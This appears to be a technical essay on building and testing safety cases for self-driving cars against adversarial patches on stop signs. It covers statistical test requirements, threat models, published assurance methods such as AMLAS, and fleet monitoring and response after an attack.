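In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were no worse. Let *R* be the probability of driving one mile without a death, which for human drivers is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers should have only a 5% chance of passing by luck, so

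$$R^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to finish the test, and a single death would extend it. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

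Large commercial fleets could drive these distances much faster. If Bolt's planned 25,000 cars each drove 5,000 hours a year at 25 mph, they would cover 275 million miles in about a month. But they would already be carrying passengers by then, and the result would apply only to the software they had used.

More test miles would not solve the problem of exposure, because the calculation assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles, and an attacker can make them differ. Suppose a car runs every stop sign that carries a certain patch, one in 1,000 of those violations kills someone, and test cars meet one patched sign per 100 million miles. In 275 million miles they would meet about three, with an expected 0.003 deaths, so the patch would almost certainly not affect the result. If someone then puts the patch on a sign that 50 of the fleet's cars pass each day, it would kill one person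 every 20 days on average. These figures are invented, but they show how a fleet could pass the mileage test and still have a weakness that anyone could exploit with a printed patch.

### A safety case for one stop sign

Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that automated driving lacks explicit requirements for building safety arguments. They distinguish arguments about the product from those about the development process, compliance, context and the soundness of the reasoning. Platform certificates mostly support the process and compliance arguments. Showing that a car responds safely to a sign with an adversarial patch requires a product argument, which can be tested if its claim is narrow.

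A safety argument for a Level 4 taxi that drives at up to 50 km/h on the mapped streets of one city might claim that a printed patch on a stop sign makes the taxi run the sign in fewer than 1 in 100 approaches. The developer would have to justify that number, for example by comparing the taxi with a careful human driver, who can still read the patched sign and would rarely miss it.

The threat model defines what the attacker can do. Here, the attacker may put one or more printed patches on the sign or beside it, provided people can still read the sign. They know the car's networks and defences completely, since a developer can't count on secrecy. They can't touch the car, change its map, or use lamps or lasers. Attacks of these kinds would need separate claims.

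In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and the threat analysis from ISO/SAE 21434 to the same perception network, so that the safety and security teams don't both overlook an adversarial attack. In their example, an adversarial patch stuck on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road. They rate the impact and the overall risk as high, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close. These ratings are a good reason to include patches in the safety case, but they are expert judgements and don't show how often a patch would work.

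The claim then depends on the sub-claims below. The 33 metres in the table is the distance the car needs to stop gently from 50 km/h.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rebuttal it must survive |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model covers the patches an attacker would realistically use | Joint safety and security analysis, checked against published attacks | Several small stickers work where one patch doesn't |
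| The car stays within its ODD | Tests at the limits of speed, light and mapped area | The patch works best at dusk, which is inside the ODD |
| Detection: the tracker confirms the patched sign at least 33 metres before the line | Track and closed-loop tests with patches designed against this network | The testers' patches were too weak |
| Map: the sign is in the map, and a missed detection doesn't remove it | A survey of randomly chosen signs, and records of how quickly new ones enter the map | The attacker picks a new or temporary sign |
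| Planning: the car stops if either the camera or the map reports a stop sign | Simulations that delete every detection during an approach | An update makes the planner trust the camera over an old map |
| Fallback: if neither reports a sign, the car still slows at the junction and stops at any painted line | Track tests with the sign hidden and its map entry deleted | There is no line, or the patch also disrupts line detection |

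Let *d* be the probability that the patch keeps the sign out of the tracker's record until it is too late to stop. Let *m* be the probability that the map also lacks the sign when that happens, and *l* the probability that the fallback then fails too. Finally, let *r* be the probability that the planner runs a sign that the camera or map has reported. Then

$$P(\text{car runs the sign}) \le d\,m\,l + r$$

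Suppose the patch always works, so *d* = 1. If the map lacks 1 sign in 200, the fallback fails 1 time in 5, and *r* is 1 in 2,000, the total is 0.15%, well below the 1% target. A developer with a good map would do well to assume *d* = 1, because the argument then doesn't depend on the detector, whose robustness is hardest to prove.

However, an attacker can choose the sign as well as the patch. If they know of a stop sign that isn't in the map, perhaps at new roadworks, *m* is 1 at that junction and the total rises to about 20%. The developer must then either exclude such streets from the ODD or show that the detector resists patches without help from the map. Emergency braking for crossing traffic belongs in a separate claim about collisions, since the car has already run the stop sign by the time it brakes.

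A car that plans directly from camera images may have no detection sub-claim to test. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers argument templates for such systems and applies them to SimLingo, a research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator. The templates concern passengers' instructions. The model must reject dangerous ones, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and follow safe ones. The templates include correct processing of camera images as a goal, but they don't cover images that someone has altered. A developer would have to test the planned path itself against patches, and would probably rely more on the map and the fallback.

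### How far published methods deal with attacks

Much of the method for building such a safety case already exists. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes a process with six stages, which cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence that fills in part of a template argument.

The guidance covers deliberate attacks only briefly. It treats a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how safety-critical the network's output is. A hidden stop sign clearly has that effect. The guidance also lists "adversarial behaviours" among the causes of bad inputs that engineers must plan for when they install the network in the car, but it gives no method for finding those inputs.

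*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also perform well in rain, fog, glare and different light levels, and when the sign is damaged or up to half covered.

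These requirements could give false reassurance about patches. A patch over 10% of a sign counts as light obscuration, but it can do far more harm than the same area of mud because an attacker has chosen its pattern. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could also reach the 95% figure while missing 1 sign in 20 throughout the approach. Patched signs would make up far less than a twentieth of any ordinary test set, so the detector could miss all of them and still pass. Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting test data with "an adversarial mindset", but their examples are difficult natural scenes, such as a partly hidden sign in fog.

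*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Radar finds an object ahead, and a camera network decides whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data. One company led the network's development, and engineers from another tested it on 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

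Within 50 metres, the camera network missed a pedestrian in 0.18% of images. Adding the safety cage raised this to 3.2%, still below the team's limit of 7%, but cut false detections within 80 metres from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, below the limit of 0.1%. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, the car braked every time and avoided a collision in 23.

Borg and colleagues left security out of their safety case because SOTIF excludes deliberate attacks. This may matter for the safety cage, which never reconsiders an object once it has rejected it. An attacker who made a pedestrian look unfamiliar for a single frame, perhaps with a printed coat, might stop the car from braking at all. This is an inference that the team didn't test. The design makes sense for preventing false alarms but looks risky if someone is trying to hide a pedestrian, and nobody has a reason to notice that conflict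 when the safety case leaves out attackers.

The technical notes *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) outline an assurance case for an experimental self-driving vehicle and discuss how to verify machine learning in "both benign and adversarial environments".

### What the tests would have to show

SMIRK's separation of developers and testers is a good start. To test against attacks, the testers need not only separate images but also the network's parameters, the code of every defence and enough time to design new patches against the network and its defences. They should also keep these patches secret from the developers, as the AMLAS guidance recommends for test data.

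The testers should also try their attack on a copy of the car's software with the defences switched off. If the patches fail there too, their failure on the defended car is poor evidence that the defences work. The testers should report how much time and computing they used, because a stronger attacker might succeed where they failed. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes confirmatory testing, so an approval authority could perhaps repeat some of the runs.

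The main measure should be whether the car stops before the line. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that tests of perception alone, on fixed images, rarely expose the weaknesses of a connected driving system. Such tests can also exaggerate the danger. The early stop-sign attacks, for example, fooled detectors without affecting the simulated car. Testers should also count unnecessary stops, because a car that stopped at every junction would satisfy the claim.

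The number of runs comes from the same formula as the mileage estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails on at most a fraction *p* of approaches, the testers need ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) runs without a failure. If they decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need more runs.

| Highest failure rate claimed | Runs with no failure | Runs with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
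| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Wang and colleagues' tests of production cars took about three minutes per run, so 299 runs would take about 15 hours. That is feasible for one patch in one set of conditions.

Track testing requires many runs because the attacker chooses the conditions. Suppose the team tests ten combinations of patch, speed and light 30 times each and sees no failures. The 300 runs support an upper limit of 1% on the average failure rate across all ten. But the 30 runs for any single combination support a limit of only about 10%, and an attacker needs just one combination that works. A practical plan is to search thousands of combinations in simulation and test the worst ones on the track. If the car does worse on the track than the simulator predicted, the simulated results can't support the safety claim until engineers find out why.

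The tests have to use the camera, computer and software version that customers will get. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the in-car computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification on that hardware.

Each update then calls for another round of testing, which the AMLAS guidance also requires. The testers should design patches against the new version as well as reusing the old ones, perhaps starting from the old patterns to save time. An old patch may fail simply because the weights have changed, which would make the new version look more robust than it is.

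### Why not just remove the sign?

Removing a stop sign is simpler than designing a patch, and it works on human drivers too. A self-driving car with a good map might even cope better than a driver who doesn't know the area, because the map still contains the sign. A carmaker could reasonably ask why it should spend money on defending against patches.

Concealment partly answers the objection that an attacker could simply remove the stop sign. People notice and report a missing sign, but they can still read a patched one and may think it was only vandalised. Suppose 2,000 drivers a day pass a junction, a quarter of them don't stop once the sign has gone, and the road authority replaces it after a day. Removing the sign then causes 500 missed stops. Suppose instead that a patch hides the sign from half of one fleet's cars and stays up for 30 days. If five of the fleet's cars pass each day,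 the patch causes 75 missed stops, but if 100 pass, it causes 1,500. These numbers are invented, but the objection seems to get weaker as fleets grow.

Patches are also easier to repeat than sign removal. An attacker can refine a pattern on a public model or a bought car until it works reliably, then share the file with people who don't understand the attack. One pattern could then appear at many junctions at once, whereas removing signs takes the same effort at every junction.

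The objection holds where these advantages disappear. Someone who wants to cause one crash at one junction gains little from a patch, particularly if few self-driving cars pass through it. At Level 2, an attentive driver can still see the sign and brake. If a pattern also makes the sign unreadable to people, the car does no worse than a human driver, so the threat model above excludes such patterns.

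The objection also helps set priorities. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao points out that stickers and graffiti are already common on traffic signs and could mislead a car without anyone intending it. A developer whose car fails on ordinary graffiti should fix that first, because stickers from vandals are far more common than stickers from attackers. Some of the work will probably help against both.

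### Monitoring and response after release

No test will cover every pattern, so the safety case also has to include a way for the operator to notice an attack. One way is to compare the fleet's detections with the map. Suppose cars normally miss a mapped sign in 1% of passes. If the misses were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, so the operator could have three in a row trigger an alarm. A fleet that passes a million signs a day would get about one alarm a day by chance.

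Parked vans, snow and overgrown hedges would cause many more, because they hide a sign from one car after another. Someone therefore has to look at the images, so the cars must save them even when the software detected nothing. The method doesn't protect the first few cars to pass the patch, and it can't work for signs missing from the map. The safety case is also weakest for those signs, which is another reason to keep them out of the ODD.

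Once the operator has confirmed an attack, the quickest remedy is to instruct every car to stop at that junction whatever the camera detects, and to ask the road authority to clean the sign. Neither step requires changing the network. If the same pattern turns up in several places, the operator can narrow the ODD, for example by keeping cars away from junctions with unmapped signs or suspending service at the times of day when the pattern works. A safety case should set the thresholds for these steps in advance, because the operator loses money on every parked car and may be tempted to wait.

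The operator should also report the pattern privately to the authority and to other companies that use the same network or camera. It should publish the pattern once the affected cars have a remedy, because publishing it immediately would help copycats.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the network against its requirements while the system is running and can switch to another component. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements themselves are still right. They cite an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its use in practice revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, and the team reopened its hazard analysis. A carmaker would have to do the same if, say, a pattern on the back of a bus made the network miss a stop sign further down the road, because the threat model above covers only patches on or beside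 the sign.

Retraining the network takes longest, because engineers have to revalidate it and the testers have to attack it again. The operator can then send the new version to a small part of the fleet and compare how often cars running the old and new versions detect the same signs. The operator should keep the instruction to stop at the affected junctions in force until every car has the update.
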